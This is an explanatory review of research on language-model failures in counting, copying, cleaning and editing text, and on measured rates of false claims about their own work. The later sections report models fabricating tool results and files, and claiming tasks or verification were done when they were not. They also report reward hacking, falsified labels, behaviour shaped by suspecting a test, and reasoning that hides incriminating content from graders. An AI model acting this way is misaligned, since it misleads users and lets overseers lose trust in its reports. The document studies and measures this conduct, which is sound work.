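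The studies also trained their probes differently. Ait Hou and colleagues included lengths at which the models failed, while Dai and Fan trained theirs on lengths the models could count and then applied them to longer ones. This difference could explain part of why the count seemed to survive in one study and vanish in the other. Probes trained on lengths both within and beyond a model's limit, with count and length varied separately, would give a fairer comparison.

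For letters and short lists, the evidence suggests that the model has the relevant information but uses it poorly. For long lists, it suggests that the model no longer has an exact count. Removing or altering the late blocks that supposedly override the count has restored some right answers on short lists, but not reliably.

### From small open models to leading ones

Researchers can run these tests only on models whose parameters they can access. None of the models in this section is among the strongest of 2026, and those with the clearest evidence of overriding are the smallest. Such a failure can disappear when a model doubles in size. Venkatesh found that Qwen 2.5 1.5B miscounted ten apples, but the 3B version counted them correctly.

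The letter results are especially hard to extend to other models. The researchers argue that the problem is structural, because models of 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern as smaller ones and because others have reported letter errors in GPT-4. But their models answered near chance, while GPT-4o did much better in Xu and Ma's letter test. Most of the right answers in that test were "1", but GPT-4o varied its answers and was usually right, so it was not following Qwen's rule of always saying "1". Its remaining errors may have other causes.

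Long lists offer a better comparison because leading models show the same pattern of counting accurately and then suddenly failing. Similar behaviour can still have different causes, as shown by a repair that worked in Qwen but not in Gemma.

The replies of closed models give a few hints. Gemini 3.7 Flash's tendency to answer exactly 100 too low on long lists, described in the previous section, persists when it has to write the number as separate digits. When Dai and Fan's November test asked for only the last digit, the model got it right throughout the range they tested. So this model retains part of the count even though it gets the hundreds wrong. Gemini reasons before it answers, and the error may have happened in its hidden reasoning text rather than inside the network. Google could check this in the model's activations and full reasoning, but outside researchers have only the replies.

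## Tests of cleaning, copying and editing text

In the counting tests, a model has to give a single number. When it cleans a document, it has to return the whole document with every requested change and no others. Unless it uses code, it must regenerate all of the text, including the parts that should stay the same.

Even a very small error rate adds up over a long text. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a model copies each item correctly with probability q, and the errors are independent, it copies N items perfectly with probability q^N. At 99.99% accuracy per token, the chance of a perfect copy is about 90% for 1,000 tokens but only 37% for 10,000. Real errors tend to cluster, so this is a rough guide.

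A model that is cleaning, copying or editing text may skip rows, drop a passage, reword a sentence without saying so, or change a name or number that was already right. When it removes duplicates, it may miss some or delete entries that only look alike. Separately, it may report the job as complete when it isn't. Someone who sees only the new version may not notice dropped text, because it leaves no trace, or a reworded sentence, because it usually reads well.

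### How the error rate can fall while new errors enter

The usual measure for corrected text is the character error rate. It compares the output with the correct text and counts wrong characters (substitutions), missing ones (deletions) and extra ones (insertions):

character error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / length of the correct text

Suppose a scanned page has 1,000 characters and 20 errors, a rate of 2.0%. A model repairs 18 of them and adds 12 new ones. The page now has 2 + 12 = 14 errors, so the rate has fallen to 1.4%.

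The page is better by this measure, but 12 of its 14 errors now come from the model, and they are probably harder to spot. A scanner's "tbe" is obviously a misread "the", whereas a language model tends to produce real words and believable dates. The new page is an improvement for a search engine but may be worse for someone who will quote from it.

### Correcting scanned text

Optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns scans into text, makes many mistakes on old print. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to correct such text. The test set had 740 passages from English, French and German newspapers and books, and the models did not see the scans. All four teams had a model rewrite the text directly instead of editing it with code.

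The competition used a close variant of the character error rate, which adds the insertions to the denominator so that the result can't exceed 100%. It also gave each system a preference score, which is roughly the share of passages that improved minus the share that got worse. These are the overall results for the three teams that covered every test set:

| System | Error rate | Preference score |
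|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected text | 2.26% | 0 |
| University of La Rochelle: Qwen3 14B, trained on the task | 1.76% | 0.36 |
| British Library: DeepSeek and Gemma 3, prompt only | 1.06% | 0.70 |
| French national library and Mistral AI: Mistral Small 3, trained on old documents and on the task | 0.50% | 0.90 |

The best system cut the error rate by 78%, but it used an automatic check and up to three retries. The check flagged 42% of the system's corrections as suspicious, and the retries reduced this to 6%. The British Library used only existing models and one prompt, so its result is a better guide to what someone would get by pasting a page into a chatbot.

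The gains were smallest where the text was already good. The best system reduced the error rate from 0.40% to 0.29% on the cleanest German pages and from 5.46% to 0.82% on the noisiest. Ehrmann and colleagues describe overcorrection of nearly clean text as a recurring problem.

A fourth team's results in French show that the damage can be concentrated in a minority of passages. Its model, Qwen3 8B, had a preference score of 0.595, which means that at most about a fifth of the passages got worse. The overall error rate still rose from 1.76% to 1.85%, because the damage to those passages outweighed the repairs to others.

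The scoring ignored capitals, punctuation and layout, because the competition was about making archives searchable. A system could have moved a comma in every sentence without affecting its score, although a moved comma can change the meaning of a contract. The published rates also combine errors left over from the scan with errors the models added.

Results also depend on model size and language. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) reports a character error rate as low as 1.53% on historical newspapers after correction, but the smaller models added text that wasn't in the source, which cancelled out the benefit. In *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (2025), open models reduced the error rate in English, but their corrections in Finnish were not good enough for practical use. All these results come from scanned print.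 Speech transcripts often contain real words where they don't belong, and models may handle those errors differently.

### Cleaning tables

A model can repair a misspelled hospital name by using other evidence in the table or by recalling the name from training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, separated the two by replacing the names in public tables of hospitals, films and beers with invented ones, while keeping the known errors in the same cells.

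The test covered eight models, with reasoning turned off or set to low for the four commercial ones. Each model received 20 rows at a time and returned a list of the cells to change and their new values. The models could not run code. They didn't have to copy the unchanged cells, so the test can't detect dropped rows.

The score, called F1, combines the share of a model's changes that were right with the share of errors it repaired. A perfect score is 1. In the hospital table, nearly all the errors consisted of a character replaced by "x". These are the scores for the columns that identify a hospital, such as its name, address and phone number:

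| Model | Real names | Invented names from English words | Invented names from syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

Some of this drop was unavoidable, because a model can't work out the missing digit of a random phone number from 20 rows of data. But the models often changed such cells when they could have left them alone. With syllable names, DeepSeek repaired 28 of the 219 damaged cells, while its score for finding damaged cells implies that it changed more than 120. Most of its edits therefore replaced a damaged value with another wrong one. Such edits can make the data worse, because a complete but wrong phone number is harder to notice than one with an "x" in it.

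Models also did worse with invented titles when the table still contained evidence for the right answer. In 190 rows of the film table, the year appeared as a range of three consecutive years, and the middle year was correct 88% of the time. DeepSeek chose the right year for 91% of the real films but only 18% of those with titles invented from English words, even though the ranges were identical. A company's private customer list probably resembles the invented tables more than a list of famous films, so scores on public tables may overstate how well models would do in office work.

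Models can also damage a correct table by replacing its entries with what they learned in training. Yang and colleagues gave well-known films a false director, such as Stanley Kubrick for *Taken*, and counted an answer as correct if the model left the name unchanged. With an ordinary cleaning prompt, the commercial models replaced between 39 and 57 of the 57 false names with the real ones. Many users would welcome that, so it is hard to call it an error. The clearer test used a prompt that told the models to trust the table over their own knowledge. GPT-6.1-Sol then changed none of the names, but GLM-5.3 still changed 10, DeepSeek 12 and Qwen3.8-Max 23. The models altered cities much less often than directors. The study did not include Claude or Gemini.

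Direct editing can be inconsistent within a single file. In the film table, 768 rating counts had a comma as the thousands separator, and the reference version left these commas out. In the version with syllable names, DeepSeek removed 90 of them, all in seven of the table's 50 batches. The prompt hadn't specified a number format, so either keeping or removing the commas was defensible, but the column ended up with two formats.

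Scores can be misleading because the reference table can be wrong. In Rayyan, a widely used table of medical articles, a spreadsheet program had apparently scrambled the dates in the reference version, so that 1/1/13 became 1/13/01. One cleaning system received credit for 461 repairs, of which 434 reproduced this scrambling. DeepSeek received no credit for restoring a journal's identification number to the one in the PubMed database.

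All these tests concern wrong values in individual cells. They don't measure how often a model misses a duplicate row or deletes a row that only resembles another, although removing duplicates is a common request.

### Copying long passages exactly

Copying tests isolate the part of the job where the content should stay the same. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (June 2026), Wen, Zhang and colleagues asked five leading models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to copy strings made from two symbols and to turn lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists. The models wrote the copies as text without running code, and three of them had reasoning off or set low.

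All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%. When Wen and colleagues built strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a short block and then flipping some symbols at random, the models copied the most repetitive strings least accurately.

The explanation is how a model keeps its place. It can work by position, finding the 412th symbol of the source when it is about to write the 412th symbol of the copy. Or it can search the source for the last few symbols it wrote and continue from there. This matching works well when each short sequence occurs only once, but in a repetitive text it can lead the model to the wrong place. Small models that the researchers trained on the task used both methods. The researchers also prove that two transformer layers are enough to copy by position, so training, and not only the architecture,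 seems to steer models towards matching.

Wen and colleagues chose their strings to be difficult, and ordinary prose is much easier to copy. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly but occasionally slipped on paragraphs of randomized filler Latin. An exported spreadsheet with thousands of nearly identical rows is more like the repetitive strings than like a scientific paper, so it is probably riskier to copy than a report of the same length.

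Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used more realistic material in *When Copying Is Hard*. Models had to find a passage in a contract, a scientific article or a code file and reproduce it exactly. In a separate task, they had to copy a random security key. A single wrong character counted as failure. Qwen3 8B succeeded on 16% of the contracts, 77% of the articles, 80% of the code and 67% of the keys. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model in the study, succeeded on 56% of the contracts.

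The contract scores reflect more than copying, because the models also had to decide where each clause began and ended and put it into a structured format. After training on 658 contract examples, Qwen3 8B's score rose from 16% to 96%, which suggests that many of its earlier failures came from not knowing exactly what to include or how to lay it out.

But some failures were simple copying errors. In one key, a model wrote a lowercase "p" instead of a capital "P" but copied the characters around it correctly. In another case, a model that had to quote a whole laboratory procedure stopped after the first sentence. A reader would have no reason to suspect that the procedure continued.

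Haque and colleagues gave 11 open models lists of long decimal numbers to embed in Python code. The models had to write out every number and could not load the list from a file. With 100 numbers, 41% of the runs were perfect, and one model, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded every time. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs was perfect. These failures are weak evidence about copying itself, because the best runs all stopped well short of the full list and the researchers could not rule out that a cap on output length had cut them off.

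### Making the requested changes and no others

*Instruction Capacity*, the word-replacement test described earlier, checked only whether a model made the required replacements. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, checks every word of the output. The model is given a text of random words and a list of rules for which words to replace. It can lose its place in the text, make a wrong replacement, or change a word that no rule covers.

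GPT-4o mini often changed words that its rules did not cover. In the 38% of answers that kept the original line structure, these unrequested changes outnumbered failed replacements. In 95% of the unrequested changes, the model put a replacement word from one of its rules in the wrong place. In 66% of the answers with unrequested changes, every requested replacement was correct, so a reviewer who checked only the replacements would have approved the text.

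These figures come from a small, older model working on nonsense. Kutomanov's review of other research suggests that stronger models also edit too much. When Zhu and colleagues tested code repair, GPT-5.5 fixed 82.3% of the programs but made more than four times as many unnecessary edits as Claude Opus 4.7. An instruction to preserve the original code reduced such edits by about a third.

Models drop passages more often as the text grows. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o translate code from one programming language to another, it left out substantial parts in 1.67% of cases for excerpts under 200 lines and in 47.4% for excerpts of about 700 lines, according to Kutomanov.

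### Editing one document many times

People often ask for several edits in a row, and each edit starts from the result of the last. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how damage to a document accumulates over such a series. They tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields. The documents were 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long and included accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and program code.

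Each task came with its reverse. For example, a model had to split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. If it made no mistakes, the merged file would match the original ledger. Ten round trips made 20 edits. The model made each edit in a new session, with only the current version of the files and some related documents it didn't need.

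A program for each type of document then compared the result with the original. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowered the score, while listing the ingredients in a different order did not. The table gives the average score out of 100, and the share of runs in which at least one round trip cost 10 points or more:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a severe loss |
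|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 69.9 | 60.5 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

Laban and colleagues describe the result for the three best models as a 25% loss of content, but this figure is a drop in the similarity score and does not mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. Few people convert a document back and forth ten times without looking at it, and the first column is more relevant to a single request.

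Individual documents rarely declined as steadily as the averages did. About 80% of the total loss came from round trips that each lowered the score by at least 10 points, while many others were nearly perfect. A user could see several flawless edits, stop checking, and then lose part of the document. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, which is harder to notice because the document keeps its length.

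GPT-5.4 did much worse on longer documents, ending with a score of 91.4 on those of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of 10,000. Removing the unnecessary files from its input raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. Tasks that reorganized a whole document, such as splitting and merging, caused more damage than local changes to the wording.

Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored at least 98 in ten other fields. Progress has been quick. GPT-5.4 came out 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o and scored almost five times as high. Newer models probably do better still, but we can't tell from these results by how much.

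### Rewriting the text or writing a program

Laban and colleagues found that four OpenAI models did worse when they could read and write files and run code. Their scores fell by about 6 points on average, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. This is unexpected because a program that edits a file should avoid most copying errors, and it processes the last row exactly as it does the first.

This doesn't show that programs are worse at editing. The models could run code but often wrote out the new file themselves. GPT-4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45%. The researchers also left out tasks that a short program could easily complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet, and gave the models a basic set of tools. A product that can run code won't necessarily use it to edit a document.

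Table cleaning allows a more direct comparison. *TabClean* (2026) presents a system in which a language model writes a reusable cleaning program instead of repairing cells itself. Yang and colleagues ran it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and compared it with the same model's direct edits, again scoring the columns that identify each entry:

| Table | Direct edits | Direct edits, with examples and error locations | Program |
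|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, real names | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Hospitals, syllable names | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Beers, real names | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Films, real names | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

Part of the program's advantage came from better information rather than from the use of code. It did far better on hospitals with invented names, but it had access to the whole table, where the same hospital appears in several rows. It could therefore take an undamaged value from another row, which the model couldn't do with its 20 rows. In the beer table, the errors were errors of format, such as "San Francisco CA" in a column meant for cities. Direct edits were perfect there too once the model was given examples and told which cells were wrong.

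The program failed on films because many of the missing values, such as a film's database number, were not in the file. When models edited the file directly, they recovered some of these values from their training, which also led them to overwrite the false directors. Drawing on training this way is a strength if the user wants the facts corrected, but not if the user wants the record preserved.

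A program with a bad rule damages every row the rule matches, and a simple rule can't decide whether "J. Smith" and "John Smith" are the same client. For such cases, the model can propose a list of changes and a program can apply them, leaving the rest of the file untouched. A reviewer can then check a short list instead of the whole document. But the list can contain wrong guesses, as DeepSeek's did for the hospitals, and it won't include errors the model missed.

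## How often models claim abilities or work they do not have, and why

A model that drops rows from a spreadsheet does less harm if its reply mentions the problem. Many users rely on that reply, because checking the whole file can take nearly as long as doing the work. Researchers have measured how often such replies are false by setting up situations designed to elicit false claims and by searching for false claims in ordinary use.

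### Invented laptops and invented files

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that had no tool for running code. Among more than 1,000 conversations, Transluce found 71 in which o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When challenged, the model defended its claims with elaborate explanations, much as ChatGPT had earlier said that court cases it had invented were real.

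The transcripts show that o3 could invent a method as well as a result. They can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users received such claims, because Transluce was looking for these claims and did not test the released version of the model. The test is also 20 months old.

Models that can use tools may go further and produce false evidence. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (December 2025) describes two ways an agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools, can respond when its download tool fails. It can report the failure, or it can make up the file's contents, save them locally and report success. A user who checks only that the file exists will not detect the fabrication.

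### Tests that give a model something to hide

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, measures what it calls covert actions, in which a model strategically misrepresents, omits or conceals something that users or developers would consider important. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports average covert action rates of 5.12% for o3 and 2.46% for GPT-5 across 24 test environments. In one environment, the model takes measurements with one tool and reports them to an auditor with another, so a false report is easy to detect.

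Newer models have not always done better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that in Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other covert-action tasks. A single average across the tasks would have hidden its poor result on the one most like an office assignment that can't be done as requested.

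Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on a simulated research task that required the model to label data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 41.1% of samples at one of the highest reasoning settings included references in Astra's reasoning to possibly being in a test. Apollo therefore does not treat the low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere.

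OpenAI ran two simpler tests of its own. The first used coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports of completed actions, tool access, checking or background work. GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims four times as often as Astra when both ran at maximum reasoning effort. The second test asked a question that would normally need a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra.

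These ratios show progress but not how often the models still make false claims, because a fall from 40% to 10% and one from 0.4% to 0.1% are both fourfold. OpenAI also warns that the coding tasks don't reflect the rate in normal use, and it ran both tests without the standard instructions its products include to discourage such claims.

The smaller Luna models improved less than the Sol models. In updated versions of the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of false reports about coding was nearly eight times GPT-6 Sol's, while GPT-5.6 Luna's was a little over three times GPT-6 Luna's. When search was unavailable, the ratios were nearly 16 for Sol and nearly three for Luna. Free ChatGPT users still get GPT-5.6 Luna, so they have not benefited from the GPT-6 improvements.

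### How OpenAI replays real conversations

Tests like these can't show how often a false claim turns up on an ordinary working day. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI estimates this by replaying real conversations with a new model:

1. A program picks a user's message at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. It keeps everything up to that message and discards the rest.
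2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. A grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the reply along with the new model's hidden reasoning and decides whether it fits any of 20 categories of misbehavior.
4. If OpenAI releases the model, the same graders label a sample of its real replies, which shows how good the forecast was.

Replay has an advantage over invented tasks because the conversations look real. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from a test, it classified 98.9% to 100% of conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of transcripts from real use and 5.1% from replay. A model that behaves better when it detects a test therefore has far fewer cues in a replayed conversation.

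The method also produces absolute rates, which the table gives as flagged replies per 100,000 for the categories closest to false claims about work, tools or experience. The forecast comes from using GPT-5.4 to replay GPT-5.2's conversations.

| OpenAI's category | What it covers | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presents something as true although the reasoning indicates it is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
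| Misrepresenting work completion | Claims to have done the task or answered the question without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Conceals uncertainty | Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | Misstates a tool's output or invents a result | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | Uses the browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
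| Claims real-world experiences | Claims first-hand experiences, possessions or contacts | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Claims background work | Tells the user it is working in the background when it is not | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

In March 2026, about one in 390 GPT-5.4 replies falsely presented a task as done, about one in 480 misreported or invented the result of a tool, and about one in 12,000 falsely claimed background work.

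### What a rate per 100,000 means for someone at work

These rates are low partly because they count every reply, and many ChatGPT messages don't call for a tool or set a task that the model could falsely claim to have finished. If one reply in ten involved a tool, and all the false claims about tools came from those replies, about 2% of those replies would contain a false claim. Williams and colleagues don't report a separate rate for requests that involve a tool or such a task, which is the figure a professional user would want.

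Longer sessions are also more likely to contain a false claim. If each reply had an independent 0.259% chance of misrepresenting completed work, a session of 20 replies would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one misrepresentation. Like copying errors, false claims probably cluster, so the risk will be much lower in some sessions and much higher in others.

The sample leaves out a good deal of office work. It excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and software that uses the models through OpenAI's developer interface. It also excludes every conversation with an attached file, such as a request to remove duplicates from an uploaded spreadsheet, because the replay system couldn't process attachments. The rates cover only the "Thinking" versions of the models, so they don't apply to the voice mode that claimed to have timed a run.

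False claims about tools more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while misrepresented work and concealed uncertainty barely changed. Replay closely predicted this increase, at 198 per 100,000 against an actual figure of 207.

It did badly elsewhere, forecasting a rate about 21 times too low for calculator hacking and 2.5 times too low for fabricated facts. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the replay system and the real product, such as how tools behave. Over three releases, predicted and real rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, but among categories whose rates changed by at least half, they beat that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

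### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI used it to replay conversations from GPT-5.4 and found that some kinds of deception had become more common and others less common. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, reads OpenAI's chart as showing that fabricated tool results and partial answers presented as complete became much less common. Overconfident answers and pretending to be human became more common.

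The size of the improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 depends on which GPT-5.4 rates are used. OpenAI reports GPT-5.4's rates both in real use and in replay, and the two differ noticeably. GPT-5.5's rates come only from replay, so the fairer comparison is with GPT-5.4 in replay, and on that basis thezvi judges the overall result roughly a draw. Fabricated facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms. A grader could mistake an altered name or date for a fabrication.

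OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares replays of GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, with replays of GPT-5.5, which removes some of this bias. It forecast about 30% fewer misrepresentations of completed work and 10% less concealed uncertainty with the new model. OpenAI called a change significant if chance alone would produce one as large less than 10% of the time, and it didn't correct for testing several categories. In a test of ten categories with no real changes, one false alarm would be normal. The 30% decrease is large enough to take seriously, but I would put little weight on the 10% one.

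Calculator hacking did not appear in the GPT-5.6 replay. That is encouraging, but replay had also predicted that the behavior would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, and it tripled instead.

Multiplying these percentages would not give a valid trend from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI changed the replay system so much in between that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use.

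### False reports in coding work

OpenAI also replays coding tasks that its employees gave to Codex. The model being tested may make many tool calls before it reports back, so it has more work that it could describe incorrectly. Another model simulates the tools' responses so that an unreleased model can't damage real systems.

For GPT-5.5, this showed a small overall increase in misbehavior compared with GPT-5.4, nearly all of it of low severity. One pattern that became more common was the model acting as if it had done work that already existed.

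GPT-5.6 Sol provided a clearer example when it edited an internal research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although its reasoning showed that this had not happened. When the user challenged it, the model found that the script assigned the expected answer instead of computing it from the integral. False claims of verification are especially worrying because they persuade people to stop checking. OpenAI reports other cases in which the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, though it describes the absolute rates as low.

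Graders found low-severity misbehavior in 13.62% of 54,218 tasks replayed with GPT-6 Astra, down from 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. Serious cases fell from 73 to 34. The low-severity group includes exaggerated confidence and success, but also other faults such as ignoring instructions, so the 13.62% does not measure false reports alone. It still suggests that users who delegate long tasks should expect minor misreporting far more often than the chat figures imply.

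### How far to trust the labels

Automated graders, not people, read the hundreds of thousands of replies behind these rates, and small grading errors matter when the behavior is rare. A grader that wrongly flags one honest reply in 1,000 would add about 100 cases per 100,000, well over a third of GPT-5.4's rate for misrepresented work. The grader for false claims about tools must make fewer such errors, since it flagged only 65 replies per 100,000 from GPT-5.2. But OpenAI acknowledges that the grader for fabricated facts has lower precision. Graders can also miss false claims, which would make the true rates higher.

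The graders rely on the model's hidden reasoning, but OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information there. Some of the apparent improvement in coding work could therefore come from misbehavior that the graders no longer see. The search test avoids this problem because it checks only whether the model admits in its final message that search was unavailable. Astra did much better on that test too, so the improvement is probably real, but its size in the replayed coding tasks is uncertain.

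Rates for a single model often varied more from week to week than they did between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI updates its products between releases. Small differences between models therefore mean little, and the rise from 256.0 to 259.1 in misrepresented work is best read as no change.

OpenAI also chooses the categories, writes the graders and decides what to publish about its own products. It deserves credit for publishing unflattering results and registering its GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly. It filed revised forecasts after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The team later corrected two mistakes, including a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7 and made replay look better than it was.

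Outsiders can't fully repeat this work because, as OpenAI points out, labs generally can't share private conversations. They can partly make up for this with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each new model, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, and other researchers could use the same method on Claude or Gemini. All the rates given here are for OpenAI's models and may not hold for other companies' products.

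### Whether a model can predict its own success

A model that could predict its failures could warn the user before starting. Researchers test this ability by asking a model to estimate its score, then comparing the estimate with the result. The estimates are well calibrated if, for example, the model succeeds on about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance.

In the Carnegie Mellon study of overconfidence cited earlier, an older version of Google's Gemini predicted that it would correctly identify about 10 of 20 hand-drawn sketches. On average it identified fewer than one, but afterwards it estimated that it had got more than 14 right. People in the same study, by contrast, tended to lower their estimates after doing a task.

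This result shows that asking a model to assess its work afterwards can produce a less accurate estimate than asking beforehand. A user who asks "Are you sure you got them all?" may prompt the same error. But the result comes from one model on one unusual task, so it doesn't establish how well a 2026 model can predict whether it will count a list correctly.

### Why models make these claims

Models imitate the people in their training text, which explains the content of their false claims. Programmers mention their laptops, for example, and people who agree to time a run usually own a watch. This explanation fits ChatGPT's claims of first-hand experiences, possessions or contacts well. GPT-5.4 made about 35 such claims per 100,000 replies. Imitation doesn't explain as well why false claims about tools tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, since both models learned from large amounts of human writing.

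Later training seems to have a larger effect on how often models make these claims. If the person or program grading a reply in training can't tell whether the model checked its work, "I verified this" earns the same reward whether it is true or false. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the general problem of a model taking a shortcut or pursuing the wrong objective while its final output still looks correct.

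Calculator hacking, in which a model opens the browser to add two numbers and so appears to have done research, is probably an example. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues classify it as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

Apollo's GPT-5 results also suggest that training affects how often models misbehave. A "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual safety training, took covert actions 28.36% of the time, more than ten times as often as the standard version. The two versions differ in more than their training on honesty, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it does show that developers can change the rate a great deal without changing the model's basic design. OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior in coding came partly from its greater persistence, and found that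 the misbehavior could be worse when instructions told the model to keep going. An office user who writes "do not stop until this is finished" may have the same effect.

Models sometimes make false claims because they lack information about their tools. The voice model that agreed to time a run, for example, may not have been told it had no timer. A list of available tools could prevent that kind of mistake. But missing information can't explain the cases in which a model's reasoning mentions the problem and its reply leaves it out. When OpenAI gave models faulty tools or impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol detected that its tools were unavailable, often treated the failure as temporary, and in some cases still presented unverified work as complete. GPT-5.5's reasoning more often stated explicitly that it would answer as though it had made the changes.

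A different kind of missing information may explain why o3 defended its claims so elaborately. OpenAI's reasoning models at that time did not normally carry their hidden reasoning over from one reply to the next. When a user asked how o3 had obtained a number, it could no longer see its earlier reasoning and had to produce a plausible account. This can account for the false explanation but not for the first false claim, which o3 made while its reasoning was still available. In the case of the equation in the research draft, the script still existed, so GPT-5.6 Sol could read it and correct itself once challenged.

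Even when a model's reasoning is available, it may not show what determined the answer. In a test with medical questions, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a patient's own guess at the diagnosis. In its reasoning, the model treated the guess with suspicion and did not cite it as evidence, but it was still more likely to choose that diagnosis when the patient had suggested it. OpenAI concluded that the reasoning had become less faithful to how the model made decisions. There was a smaller mismatch in promises of background work. GPT-5.6 Sol made very few of these promises, but when it did, it had often planned in its reasoning not to.

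Training is the explanation with the strongest evidence, because the rates of false claims rise and fall sharply between models that work in much the same way. The other explanations matter more for particular claims: imitation for the claim about the laptop, missing information for the claim about the timer, and lost reasoning for o3's excuses.

### Whether to call it lying

People disagree about whether a language model can lie. In ordinary use, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes to mislead. By this definition, a wrong count is not a lie, and neither is a model's promise to time a run when it has no information about whether it has a timer. Calling every false claim a lie also suggests a motive, which readers can't infer from the reply alone.

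There is a serious case for using the word "lying" more narrowly. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates accuracy (whether a model's beliefs are correct) from honesty (whether its statements match those beliefs). On this test, larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many leading models contradicted their beliefs when the prompt pressured them to. If lying only requires that a model tell the user something that conflicts with what it otherwise treats as true, researchers can measure it without settling whether the model has intentions like a person's.

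OpenAI's labels don't clearly separate errors from lies. "Lying about tools" covers any misstated or invented tool result, so it could include an accidental misreading of a search page. "Fabricated facts", despite its more neutral name, is closer to the ordinary meaning of a lie, because it applies only when the model's reasoning indicates that the statement is untrue. That evidence is imperfect, since the reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply.

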